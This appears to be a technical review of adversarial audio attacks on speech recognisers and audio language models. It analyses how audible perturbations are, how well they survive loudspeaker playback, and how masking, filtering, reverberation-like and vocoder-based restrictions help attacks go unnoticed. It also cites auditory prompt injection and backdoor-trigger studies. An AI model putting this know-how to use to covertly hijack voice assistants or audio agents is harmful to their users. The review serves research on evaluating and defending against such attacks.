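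These correlations are weaker evidence about adversarial attacks than the paper's title suggests. Liu and colleagues used random noise, noise in a single frequency band, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression of the volume range as stand-ins for changes computed from a model's gradients. This mixture is particularly hard to rank by SNR, because once a change in pitch or speed puts two waveforms out of step, their difference has about twice the power of the original, and the SNR is about −3 dB whether the change is slight or obvious. SNR would probably rank clips much better if they differed only in the amount of hiss. The volunteers also chose only which version they found more similar, so their choices don't show whether they would have noticed a change in either one.

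The tokenizer study provides a similar example with real attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with two older ones, E2E-VGuard and AudioShield, whose average SNRs on the English test set were 12.9 and −2.4 dB. AudioShield's changes therefore had more than 30 times the power, but the volunteers rated the quality of the two attacks almost the same, at 2.67 and 2.63. Their ratings for similarity to the original speaker differed much more, at 3.98 for E2E-VGuard and 1.66 for AudioShield. AudioShield alters an internal representation of the speech and rebuilds the waveform from it, and SNR does not distinguish the resulting change in voice from added hiss.

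PESQ predicts how good speech will sound overall, not how likely a listener is to notice a change. It is also designed for speech, and Chen and colleagues advise caution about their own PESQ results for music.

Scores that compare two recordings also depend on the choice of reference. Chen and colleagues compared their reverberation-like attack with the dry originals and found SNRs below −4 dB and PESQ scores below 1.9. The same attack had SNRs of 18.7 to 30.3 dB and PESQ scores of 3.1 to 3.8 when compared with recordings that had natural reverberation. The second comparison is fairer for the listening test because it matches what the volunteers had to do. Somebody who knows the original was recorded in a quiet studio might find the first more relevant.

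Averages can also hide a small but audible fault. Schwarzer and colleagues tried margins of 8, 12 and 16 dB below the masking thresholds. Listening themselves, they heard crackling at 8 dB that disappeared as the margin grew, yet most of their quality scores did not differ significantly between the three margins. A listener can notice a single brief crackle even though it has little effect on the clip's average quality.

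Another problem is that a score is least trustworthy when the attacker has optimised for it. When Schwarzer and colleagues used a neural network's score as the goal of an attack, the optimisation produced noise that fooled the network. STOI, which is not a neural network, also failed as a target. When they tried to make a noise-removal program output a chosen sentence, some results scored above 0.5 for similarity to that sentence, but a human listener could make out at most a faint, robotic hint of it.

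### The limits of small, forewarned groups

Most of these experiments involved between 10 and 35 people, which is too few to rule out occasional detection. If nobody in a group of n people notices an attack, the highest detection rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten listeners, p is 26%, and for 25 it is 11%. Playing more clips to the same people gives a better estimate of what they can hear, but adds little information about everyone else.

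A small listening test may include nobody who notices a perturbation, even if some people would. This matters when many people might hear an attack. Suppose one person in 20 notices a perturbation, and listeners judge independently. A test with 25 people would have a 28% chance of finding nobody who notices it. If 20 other people heard the recording, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them noticed.

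Forewarning, by contrast, makes listeners more likely to notice an attack. Volunteers who know that some clips are attacked listen for noise, often through headphones and with permission to replay. Many are also audio specialists or university researchers. Somebody who is cooking or following a conversation would probably notice less. The error rate of 0.07 in *AdvReverb* therefore shows what attentive listeners can hear, not how often people would notice in daily life.

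A more realistic test would hide a few attacked clips among many recordings, some with ordinary hiss, hum or compression noise. Participants would do another task, such as summarising what the speaker said, and only afterwards would researchers ask whether anything had seemed odd. They could then ask what it sounded like, which matters particularly for fixed-frequency tones because a single rating of noise or quality can't show whether listeners reacted to a hiss, a crackle or a steady pitch.

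## Why do attacks played through a loudspeaker need to be louder?

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all change a perturbation before it reaches the model. Attackers can prepare for this by making the perturbation work in many simulated rooms, but the result usually has more power relative to the carrier audio and is easier to hear. One experiment from 2026 suggests that attacks which alter the speech itself, instead of adding noise to it, may avoid much of this increase in audibility.

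### From the file to the microphone

The microphone records approximately

y = h ∗ (x + δ) + b

Here b is background noise, and h is the impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. The ∗ stands for convolution with h as the filter, so each sample of the file adds a scaled copy of h to the recording.

The carrier x and the perturbation δ pass through the same h, so the SNR stays roughly the same. The carrier's words usually remain recognisable, because a useful recogniser has to understand speech in many different rooms. An ordinary perturbation depends on the exact values of thousands of samples, and h changes nearly all of them, so the attack can fail. Turning up the playback volume helps against background noise but not against h, which affects loud and quiet sounds alike. The simplest way to make the attack more reliable is to make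 δ stronger relative to x, but the carrier then masks less of it.

Small loudspeakers reproduce little bass, so they lose much of a perturbation's low-frequency energy. That loss alone could make an attack fail, since most of the attacks on Qwen2-Audio stopped working when Chen, Kim and colleagues deleted a single frequency band.

Echoes arrive later than the direct sound and can cancel part of it. An echo with half the amplitude of the direct sound raises the total to 1.5 times the direct amplitude if the two are in step, and lowers it to 0.5 times if they are half a cycle apart, a range of 9.5 dB. At 4 kHz, where the wavelength is about 8.6 cm, lengthening the echo's path by 4.3 cm is enough to go from one extreme to the other, so moving the microphone slightly changes the pattern of peaks and dips. Echoes also carry a change meant for one speech sound into the next. In a room with a reverberation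 time (the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB) of 0.42 seconds, the level drops by only 14 dB in the first tenth of a second.

Background noise covers weak perturbations. Suppose speech reaches a microphone half a metre away at 60 dB, in a room with 35 dB of noise. A perturbation 27 dB quieter than the speech arrives at 33 dB, just below the noise. At 3 metres, the direct sound is about 16 dB weaker, so the perturbation arrives at about 17 dB. A model may still respond to a pattern below the noise, but Carlini and Wagner found that even slight random noise could break their attack.

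A recogniser divides a recording into short steps, and the attacker also can't know where the first step will begin relative to the sound. Wav2vec 2.0 produces one output for every 320 samples, so there are 320 possible alignments. The microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others, and the device may filter the signal further.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tested how much some of these effects matter. The attack made the recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence from audio played by a portable speaker and recorded by a laptop. Protopopov simulated the devices' frequency response, more than 700 rooms and random time shifts while optimising the attack, then left out one of these simulations at a time. The word error rate in the table counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the attacker's sentence,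 so a lower rate means a better attack.

| Simulation left out | Exact matches | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| Frequency response | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Rooms | 0 of 10 | 87% |
| Time shifts | 1 of 10 | 24% |

Each row comes from one recording played ten times, so the difference between four matches and two could be chance. The 87% error rate without simulated rooms is harder to attribute to chance.

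### The cost of preparing for many rooms

A short derivation shows why an attack that works in many rooms needs more energy than one made for a single known room. At each frequency, the impulse response is the sum of the direct sound and the echoes. If the attacker knows the room exactly, the perturbation can exploit both. Across many rooms, the phase of the echoes is close to random, so they help in one room as much as they hurt in another, and only the direct sound gives a reliable benefit. To lower the loss by the same average amount, the perturbation's energy has to grow by a factor of

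1 + (energy of the echoes ÷ energy of the direct sound)

Where the echoes and the direct sound have equal energy, the factor is 2, or 3 dB. At twice that distance from the loudspeaker, the direct sound has a quarter of the energy and the echoes are about as strong as before, so the factor is 5, or 7 dB. An attack has to be louder still to work in unfavourable rooms, not just on average. The derivation assumes a small perturbation and the same gradient in every room, so it is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

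*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, by Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, tested the effect of room simulation by running attacks with and without it on the same 50 recordings. The last column shows the judgments of the 25 listeners, who heard clips one at a time and called 82% of the originals clean.

| Limit on the perturbation | Optimised for rooms? | Average SNR | Word error rate in simulated rooms | Clips judged clean |
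|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty | No | 22.7 dB | 100% | 14% |
| Energy penalty | Yes | 15.6 dB | 37% | 2% |
| Masking | No | 7.1 dB | 100% | 36% |
| Masking | Yes | 3.6 dB | 26% | 6% |

Optimising the perturbation with simulated rooms multiplied its power by about five when an energy penalty was used, and roughly doubled it when masking was used. Listeners noticed the difference in both cases. The optimisation also failed more often. With the energy penalty, it found a working perturbation in 72% of attempts with simulated rooms, compared with 95% without them.

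*Imperio* (2019), an attack on the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi, added louder noise when it simulated longer echoes. Simulating 8,192 samples of echo instead of 512 lowered the segmental SNR (the average SNR over short stretches of audio) from 7.6 to 3.2 dB, which means the noise had almost three times the power. The longer simulation also made the attack more accurate, reducing the word error rate in the most reverberant setting from 92% to 69%. Some perturbations pushed the audio so far beyond the maximum sample value that the researchers had to leave those recordings out of the playback tests.

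It is unclear how much an attacker gains by knowing the room. When Ettenhofer and colleagues matched the simulated reverberation time to their office, the word error rate for one target phrase fell from 95% to 75%. In *Imperio*, however, five of 20 general attacks on speech succeeded, compared with two of 20 tailored to the room. These comparisons measure how well the attacks worked rather than how much power they used, so they don't test the energy factor directly.

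### The first attacks tested in rooms

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Later that year, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, by Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma, reported success against the same recogniser, DeepSpeech. They hid phrases of two or three words, such as "open the door", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. A small loudspeaker played the clips to a microphone about half a metre away. In a second test, they broadcast the clips to a portable radio.

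Each of the six combinations of clip and phrase had a version that worked in all ten playbacks by each route. These versions had SNRs from 0.2 to 13.4 dB, averaging about 7 dB. At 0.2 dB, the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music. Accepting versions that worked at least half the time raised the average to just under 10 dB.

The success rate is perfect partly because of how the versions were selected. The researchers tried about 500 intermediate versions for each combination and reported the quietest one that never failed in 20 playbacks. A version that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20, so the true rates could be somewhat below 100%.

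Yakura and Sakuma confined the perturbation to frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers reproduce well. Human hearing is also sensitive in that range, which makes the perturbation easier to notice. Between 32% and 56% of the online listeners reported hearing something abnormal, depending on the clip, and one compared the sound to a bad Skype connection. The survey included no unaltered clips, so some of these reports may be false alarms.

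In their experiments, simulating rooms made attacks quieter. Without room simulation, they could still get "hello world" through the air using only the frequency limit and random noise, but the SNR fell from 9.3 to −4.2 dB for the Bach clip and from 11.8 to −3.8 dB for the song, which means the perturbation needed more than 20 times as much power. An attack needs extra power to work in a real room, but simulating rooms can reduce the amount compared with simply overpowering the distortion.

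Qin, Carlini and colleagues tried to combine robustness with masking in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). They attacked Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, with full sentences, but tested the attacks only in 100 simulated rooms. The robust attacks succeeded 63 to 65% of the time, and more often when the limit on amplitude was looser. Adding a masking penalty lowered the success rate to about 50%.

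Listeners heard background noise in every robust example without masking, in 83% of those with masking, and in 6% of the clean recordings. In an earlier round, they reported noise in 23% of masked examples that were not built for rooms and in 19% of clean recordings. The gap between masked and clean audio therefore grew from 4 to 77 percentage points, though the researchers suspect that the obvious noise in the second round made the clean recordings seem cleaner. The noise is also obvious in the robust version among the sample recordings that accompany the work.

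Attacks were harder to carry out in real rooms than in simulated ones. *Imperio* tested 20 attacks in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, and at most five produced the exact target sentence. Errors generally increased as the loudspeaker was moved from 1 to 6 metres away, though not at every step. One attack worked from outside an office with the door open. Applying hearing thresholds to the version with short simulated echoes improved the segmental SNR from 7.6 to 11.5 dB, but the number of successes fell from five to none.

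Ettenhofer and colleagues had even less success in a small office. The word error rate was about 95% at half a metre and 99% at 3 metres, and no attack produced its full target sentence. After they matched the reverberation time, 8% of the playbacks produced the full sentence. They suspect their simulation left out important effects of the loudspeaker and microphone.

### Attacks since 2025

Protopopov tried to quieten the attack on wav2vec 2.0 by gradually increasing the weight of a masking penalty. The first version took an hour to compute and the best one took 11.5 hours. The number of optimisation steps grew exponentially with the weight, and 10,000 steps took just over two days, so Protopopov stopped long before reaching the intended weight. The attack was by then less noticeable but still sounded like noise in the recording.

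Surprisingly, the quieter version of the attack, made with the masking penalty, succeeded in four of ten playbacks, compared with none of ten for the version without it. The quieter version had also been optimised for much longer, and the program increased the penalty's weight only after the attack had worked in every simulated room. The longer optimisation could explain the improvement, and the study doesn't compare the two versions at equal computing time. It also reports no distance, playback level or listening test, so the description of the sound is the author's own impression.

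An attack can also consist of noise alone. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, optimised four-second noises that made Qwen2-Audio output a chosen phrase. A laptop played the noise and a phone recorded it. Noises optimised without simulated distortions never worked after playback. Versions that could tolerate missing frequency bands worked 70 to 100% of the time. Each percentage comes from ten trials with different random seeds for the model's output, so it shows little about how much success varies between playbacks.

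When the researchers fed files directly to the model, the attack always worked with an amplitude bound of 0.01. For playback they used a bound of 0.1, which allows 100 times the power. If every sample reached this bound, the noise would be as strong as the speech in the earlier worked example. They don't report a playback test with the lower bound, so the attack may not have needed all the extra power.

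Playback also made the attack fragile. Changing the sample rate by 20% had no effect on the original file, but it stopped the phone's recording from working. Sadasivan and colleagues call the noise stealthy but report no distance, sound level or listening test. The noise has no carrier, so only other sounds in the room could mask it.

Liao and colleagues provide the clearest exception to the pattern with an attack that changes features of the speech and rebuilds the waveform. They played 100 attacked English utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The recogniser got 78% of the words wrong, compared with 7% for clean speech played the same way. In a separate test, ten volunteers judged 86% of attacked clips indistinguishable from the originals, and the volunteers' transcripts had an error rate of 5.5%.

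A plausible explanation is that these changes resemble variations in speech, which rooms and loudspeakers usually preserve better than a finely tuned pattern of noise. The attack was also easier because any wrong words counted as success. The playback experiment, which the researchers call preliminary, used only three speakers and a fixed volume. It shows that an attack can survive playback without an obvious hiss, but it doesn't show that an unconstrained waveform perturbation can do so.

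Two other attacks use sounds that need less precise tuning. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), the attacker tampers with the model beforehand so that it reacts to a trigger sound. Playback over one metre weakened the effect, but the word error rate was still at least 80%. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), the attacker plays spoken instructions over a user's speech. The signal weakened at the longer distances tested, but the attack could still succeed. Neither result shows that a faint waveform perturbation survives playback.

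### Success that nobody in the room notices

A digital success rate measures only how often a file fools a model, but in a room the same playback must also go unnoticed by everyone present. For Qin and colleagues' robust attack with masking, about 50% of attempts succeeded and 17% of listeners' answers reported no noise. If success and audibility were independent, about 8% of attempts would succeed without a lone listener hearing noise. With three independent listeners, the figure would be about one in 400. The true figures could be lower, because louder perturbations are probably both more effective and easier to hear. But many people who hear noise would not suspect an attack.

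Qin and colleagues ran listening tests but only simulated playback in rooms. *Imperio*, Protopopov, and Sadasivan and colleagues played their attacks through the air but report no listening test. Yakura and Sakuma, Ettenhofer and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues tested both playback and listeners' reactions, but in separate experiments. The first two of these groups used online surveys, and none of the three reports the reactions of people in the room during playback. Those people might notice less than the survey participants, because distance and background noise can hide a faint hiss from both them and the microphone. They might also notice more if the attacker turns up the volume to reach a distant device.

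## Does restricting the perturbation make it less noticeable?

If the hiss arises because an attack can change any moment and any frequency, restricting the attack should reduce it. Results from several kinds of restriction mostly fit this prediction. However, restricted attacks tend to leave other traces, such as an echo or a change in the sound of the voice, and listeners have compared restricted and unrestricted attacks in only a few studies.

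A fair test would attack the same model using the same recordings, with and without the restriction, and adjust both attacks until they succeed equally often. Listeners would then judge the results without knowing which attack produced them. No study discussed here does all of this, so a difference in how noticeable two attacks are may come from their loudness or their task instead of the restriction.

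The last two columns of the table are mostly inferences from how each method works.

| Restriction | What it rules out | Trace that should fade | Trace that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking thresholds | Energy that the carrier can't cover | Hiss in pauses and at high frequencies | Noise wherever the attack exceeds the thresholds |
| Filter that varies over time | New sound where the carrier is silent | Hiss in silence | Wavering tone colour, louder background noise |
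| Fixed filter | Changes that vary over time, too | Hiss and wavering | A constant change in tone colour |
| Imitation of reverberation | Sound unrelated to the carrier | Steady hiss | Echo, blurred consonants |
| Speech rebuilt from features | Sound that the speech generator can't produce | Added noise | Altered voice or pronunciation |

### Staying under the masking thresholds

Schönherr and colleagues attacked the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi with and without masking thresholds, which are limits on how much added energy the original recording can hide at each moment and frequency. When they used the thresholds, they calculated them from the original recording and scaled down changes that came close to them. They could also let the attack exceed the thresholds by a set number of decibels.

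The table shows results for two of the test sets, one of speech and one of music. A lower word error rate again means a better attack, and the rate can exceed 100% when the output contains extra words. The audible excess is the average number of decibels by which the perturbation rose above the thresholds, counting every point below them as zero.

| Allowed excess | Word error rate, speech | Audible excess, speech | Word error rate, music | Audible excess, music |
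|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2% | 10.1 dB | 1% | 4.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB | 14% | 3.6 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB | 32% | 3.4 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB | 77% | 2.0 dB |

Tighter thresholds made the perturbation less audible, but the attack failed more often. Even with no allowance, some audible excess remained, partly because a change at one frequency spills into neighbouring frequencies. An average excess of 3.1 dB could mean a slight excess in most places or a large one in a few, which would sound different to listeners.

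The SNR of the successful attacks rose from 15.9 dB without thresholds to 21.8 dB with an allowance of 20 dB. It then fell to 19.4 dB with no allowance, so the setting with the least audible excess did not have the least noise.

Schönherr and colleagues also ran a MUSHRA test, in which people rate several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 against the original. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately poor version. Twenty-seven people listened through headphones in a soundproof booth to nine recordings of speech, music and birdsong. The unmasked attack served as the poor version and scored lowest for every recording. The masked attacks scored significantly higher, but listeners still usually preferred the original. For one birdsong recording, however, the masked attacks often scored about as high as the original.

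This is the closest thing to a fair test of the restriction, because the recordings, target sentences and listeners were the same and every attack had succeeded. But the researchers could only use recordings on which the masked attack worked, and these may be the ones that need the least noise. They also planned to exclude anyone who often rated the unmasked attack as nearly perfect, which favours the expected result, although they excluded only three of 30 people in total.

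### A recogniser that ignores inaudible sound

A masked attack works only if the model responds to sounds that people can't hear. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) found signs that Kaldi does. When they removed the inaudible parts of ordinary speech, Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7%. Kaldi may have been using those parts, or it may have made more errors because the gaps in the sound were unfamiliar.

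Dompteur, a defence against adversarial audio, removes inaudible sound before the recogniser receives it. Its filter deletes every point in the spectrogram that falls below the masking threshold. The researchers also removed frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7 kHz, and retrained Kaldi on the filtered speech. The original masked attack then never succeeded, because the filter deleted the parts of the spectrogram where the attack had placed its changes.

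In the next experiment, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence and tried to make Kaldi transcribe each of 50 recordings as the same fixed sentence. A margin controls how much the filter deletes. With a margin of 12 dB, the filter also removes sounds up to 12 dB above the threshold, many of which people can hear.

| Recogniser and attack | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR | Word error rate on ordinary speech |
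|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, unmasked attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB | 5.9% |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB | 5.9% |
| Dompteur, no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB | 6.1% |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB | 6.5% |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB | 7.4% |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 of 50 | none | 7.8% |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that the defence forced attackers to raise the noise by 24.33 dB on average, or to about 270 times the power. This is the difference between the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi (8.71 dB) and the attack on Dompteur with a 12 dB margin (−15.62 dB). But the Dompteur figure comes from only two recordings, and the Kaldi figure from 37, because just two attacks succeeded at the 12 dB margin. The 6 dB margin is a better guide to how loud a working attack becomes, since 46 attacks succeeded at that margin. The increase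 there was 13.4 dB, or about 22 times the power.

With no margin, the filter deletes only sound that the hearing model classifies as inaudible, and every attack succeeded. The noise was 5.4 dB stronger than in the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, but only 2.4 dB stronger than in the unmasked one. The main effect of removing inaudible sound was therefore to cancel the advantage of masking. The much larger increases in noise came from removing audible sound as well, which made recognition of ordinary speech somewhat less accurate.

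The researchers recruited 355 online participants for a MUSHRA listening test with two recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. For each recording, participants heard the original, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur with three different margins, and a deliberately noisier version. They report that listeners could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from both the originals and the attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

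The version that people heard accounted for about 77% of the variation in their ratings, but this main statistic is less informative than it looks. The six versions included the clean original and the deliberately noisy one, which would produce a large figure even if all the attacks sounded alike. The choice of clips, however, made the researchers' conclusion harder to reach, because they picked the cleanest successful attacks on the strictest version of Dompteur. For speech, they had few to choose from, as only two had succeeded in the main experiment.

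*AdvReverb* reports a similar reversal. Listeners detected its masked attack far more easily when the attack had to work after filtering. A masking limit can make an attack less noticeable, but the benefit depends on the model being sensitive to sound that people miss.

### Confining the noise to a narrower band

An attacker could also avoid high frequencies, where speech is weak and a hiss is easy to hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested a version of this without the masking filter. They trained recognisers that use only part of the spectrum and confined the attack to that part.

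Restricting the noise's frequency range hardly weakened it. With a range of 300 to 7,000 Hz, 18 of 20 attacks succeeded at an average segmental SNR of 7.8 dB. With 300 to 3,000 Hz, 11 of 20 succeeded at 7.3 dB. If the noise is flat within each range, reducing the bandwidth from 6,700 Hz to 2,700 Hz raises the noise level at each remaining frequency by about 4 dB, and the slightly lower SNR adds another 0.5 dB. An auditory filter at 1 kHz would therefore receive about 4.5 dB more noise.

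The narrower range removes the high-frequency patches from the spectrogram, and stronger speech may cover more of the remaining noise, except in pauses. Nobody played these versions to listeners, so it is unclear whether they would find the narrower noise less noticeable.

### Filtering instead of adding

A filter changes the strength of sounds that are already in the recording. If X is the carrier's value at some moment and frequency, and H is the filter's setting there, then approximately:

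altered recording = H · X

change = (H − 1) · X

The change is zero where the carrier is silent (X = 0) and rises and falls with the carrier elsewhere. Doubling the amplitude at one frequency (H = 2) makes the change as strong as the original, for an SNR of 0 dB. A hiss at that SNR would be as loud as the speech, but the filtered version only sounds 6 dB louder at that frequency. A filter can therefore make a large numerical change without adding obvious noise.

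*Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering* (O’Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues) uses this idea to attack a speaker verification system, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. For a four-second recording, the attack adjusts 8,064 filter values, whereas an ordinary waveform perturbation adjusts 64,000 samples.

The attack was tested in a 3.3 by 3.6 metre room with 41 dB of background noise. A small Bluetooth loudspeaker played 40 filtered recordings and 40 made with a masked additive attack, and a laptop recorded the playback.

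| Test | Masked additive attack | Filtering attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 m | 92.5% | 100% |
| Success at 3.5 m | 90% | 90% |
| Judged closer to the original | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Largest change to a sample (L∞) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Size of the whole change (L2) | 1.97 | 6.59 |

The two attacks worked about equally well in the room, and the difference at 1 metre comes from three of 40 recordings. In the listening test, 60 online workers heard the original and both attacked versions of a recording, and chose the attacked version that sounded more like the original. Over 1,200 judgements, they favoured the filtered version about two to one, even though its changes were about three times as large by both measures and had roughly 11 times the energy.

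This result is good evidence against treating the size of a perturbation as a measure of how it sounds. The statistical uncertainty depends on how much the listeners agreed about each recording. If all 1,200 judgements were independent, the 95% range would be about 63 to 69%. If everyone had made the same choice for each recording, there would effectively be only 40 judgements, and the range would be about 51 to 81%. According to the paper, the analysis includes only people who passed every control question, so the percentages rest on fewer than 1,200 judgements unless all 60 people passed.

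The test compared filtering with an additive attack that already used masking, so it doesn't directly show how filtering compares with an unconstrained attack. The Interactive Audio Lab page has a plain additive version of each recording, but the listening study didn't include it. If listeners prefer masked noise to plain noise, and filtering to masked noise, they would probably also prefer filtering to plain noise. But this inference combines results from different models and tasks, and masked attacks designed for playback in rooms can be noisy, as the one by Qin and colleagues was.

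People might also hear both changes easily and just prefer a dull or wavering voice to a hiss. Filters may work especially well against speaker verification, because the attack has to change the voice's apparent identity but doesn't have to produce a chosen sentence.

### A filter that never changes

*Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, ICASSP 2026) restricts the perturbation further. It uses a filter whose setting at each frequency stays fixed for the whole recording, so the filter has only 64 or 128 values, depending on the model. It can't add hiss to silence or make the sound waver. The result should resemble a recording from a different microphone or room.

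The researchers attacked two audio classifiers on collections of everyday sounds, spoken commands and musical notes. Accuracy fell on all three, even with small changes to the filter. Optimised filters lowered accuracy significantly more than random ones in five of the six combinations of model and collection. They had no significant advantage in the sixth, where one model identified musical instruments, so its mistakes may reflect a general weakness to changes in tone colour.

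Dettmer and colleagues argue that the altered recordings sound more natural than those from conventional attacks because the filter leaves rhythms and other patterns in time intact. They publish examples and call for a study with people, but report no listening test. Their argument is plausible for small changes. At the widest setting they tested, however, the filter could double or remove a frequency band, and in principle could silence the whole recording, which listeners would easily notice.

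The restriction also makes the attacker's task harder in a way these results don't capture, because any wrong label counted as success. A fixed filter may be enough to make a classifier confuse two instruments, but that doesn't show it could make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence.

### Hiding the change in an echo

An echo is a delayed and weakened copy of the carrier, so it follows the rhythm and pitch of the speech. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared additive perturbations with changes that imitate reverberation, using 15 recordings and five audio language models. Higher values in the table mean better quality, except for mel cepstral distortion, where lower is better. PESQ and STOI apply only to speech.

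| Type of change | Carrier | SNR | Mel cepstral distortion | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, amplitude bound | Speech | 9.9 dB | 8.4 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| | Other sounds | 12.8 dB | 4.2 | | |
| | Music | 14.7 dB | 5.7 | | |
| Additive, energy penalty | Speech | 22.2 dB | 5.6 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| | Other sounds | 25.3 dB | 3.0 | | |
| | Music | 27.2 dB | 3.6 | | |
| Reverberation-like | Speech | 29.3 dB | 4.2 | 3.16 | 0.92 |
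| | Other sounds | 28.6 dB | 2.4 | | |
| | Music | 30.1 dB | 2.8 | | |

The reverberation-like changes had the best scores throughout. In the published spectra, the additive attacks left irregular, high-energy artefacts, while the reverberation-like version looked much like the same recording with natural reverberation. Chen and colleagues left out masked attacks, citing *Dompteur* as evidence that simple filtering removes them.

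For the additive attacks, replacing the amplitude bound with an energy penalty raised the SNR by about 12 dB for every type of carrier, cutting the noise power to roughly a seventeenth. Imitating reverberation raised the SNR by a further 3 to 7 dB. At least by this measure, how an attacker limits the size of a change can matter as much as the kind of change. The comparison lists no success rates for the three attacks, so some of the differences could reflect how often each one succeeded.

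No people took part in the study, so the word "imperceptible" in the title is based on computed scores. These scores also depend on a disputed choice of reference recording. Chen and colleagues used the original recording as the reference for the additive attacks, but added natural reverberation to it for the reverberation-like attack.

### Does a reverberant reference flatter the method?

The score leaves out most of the echo because its reference is the reverberant copy, not the dry original. Suppose the echoes have half the power of the direct sound and are uncorrelated with it. A copy with natural reverberation and no attack would then have an SNR of about 3 dB against the dry original. Adding an attack that scores 29 dB against the reverberant copy would hardly change this. The 29 dB figure measures how closely the attack resembles ordinary reverberation, but it does not measure how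 much reverberation the listener hears.

The same method would make a noisy attack look quiet. An attacker could add ordinary hiss at an SNR of 14 dB, then add an adversarial perturbation 29 dB weaker than the speech, and use the hissy recording as the reference. The score would be 29 dB even though anyone could hear the hiss.

Chen and colleagues call their choice of a reverberant reference fair, and there is a good argument for it. Most people never hear the dry original, and many ordinary recordings contain some reverberation. A listener who hears an echo may assume the recording was made in a large room, and the volunteers in *AdvReverb* struggled to tell an adversarial echo from natural ones. The reverberant reference is reasonable for judging whether an attack seems conspicuous, but not for judging whether people can hear a change.

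Even a natural-sounding echo may be out of place in a close-up voice message or an outdoor scene. If an attacker alters only part of a file, the apparent size of the room will change partway through.

The comparison is still uneven because the additive attacks weren't applied to reverberant recordings, in which reverberation fills pauses and can cover some of the noise. With a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, the sound after a word fades by 22 dB in about 0.15 seconds. A flat hiss 22 dB weaker than the speech would therefore stay quieter than the reverberation for most of a short pause. A fairer experiment would apply additive perturbations to the reverberant recordings, use those recordings as the reference for every attack, and ask people to listen.

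### Rebuilding the speech

Liao and colleagues rebuild speech from altered features with a program called a vocoder. Because the vocoder was trained on speech, it is unlikely to add an unrelated hiss. The changes are more likely to affect the voice or pronunciation.

The researchers measured quality with NISQA and two similar neural networks, none of which uses the original recording for comparison.

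| Quality score | Clean speech | Attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 3.07 | 2.95 |
| NISQA | 3.71 | 3.53 |
| UTMOS | 3.76 | 3.59 |

All three scores fell slightly. They measure how good the speech sounds, so they might not reflect a change that leaves the voice clear but makes it sound like someone else.

The attack still needed other limits besides the vocoder. The researchers added penalties for sudden jumps in the features and for extra high-frequency energy, because unrestrained changes could cause unstable speech and high-frequency artefacts. Quality fell when they removed these penalties, and fell substantially when they allowed larger changes to the features. Surprisingly, removing the penalties also weakened the attack. The researchers suggest that the penalties guide the search towards changes that the vocoder can turn into natural speech.

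Besides comparing pairs of clips, the ten volunteers listened to attacked clips alone and found no significant distortion in 92% of them. The paper gives no such figure for clean clips heard alone, so we can't tell whether the other 8% were real detections, since listeners might have flagged clean clips just as often.

The listening test didn't include an additive attack either, so it doesn't measure the improvement over an unconstrained waveform perturbation. It does support the claim that an attack can avoid obvious noise. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more listeners and more varied listening conditions to establish how noticeable the changes are.

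### Would the same restrictions remove steady tones?

None of these studies reports steady tones in its restricted or unrestricted attacks, so the attacks' effect on tones has to be inferred.

A masking limit should suppress a tone during pauses, when nothing covers it. The tone could remain under strong speech at nearby frequencies, and would then come and go with the words. A filter can't create a tone in silence, but it can strengthen background noise in a narrow band. The bands in O'Reilly and colleagues' filter are about 62 Hz wide, and noise of that width oscillates regularly for only about 16 milliseconds, so it would sound more like coloured noise than a clear pitch.

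Echoes that repeat at regular intervals can produce a pitch. A series of echoes 5 milliseconds apart strengthens frequencies at multiples of 200 Hz and can make a voice sound metallic. This effect fades soon after the voice stops, whereas a tone added to the waveform can continue through a pause.

A vocoder could also add tones of its own. The vocoder Liao and colleagues used builds its waveform through upsampling layers, like the generators in which Pons and colleagues found steady tones before training. Training usually removes most of these tones, and Liao and colleagues describe none in their example.

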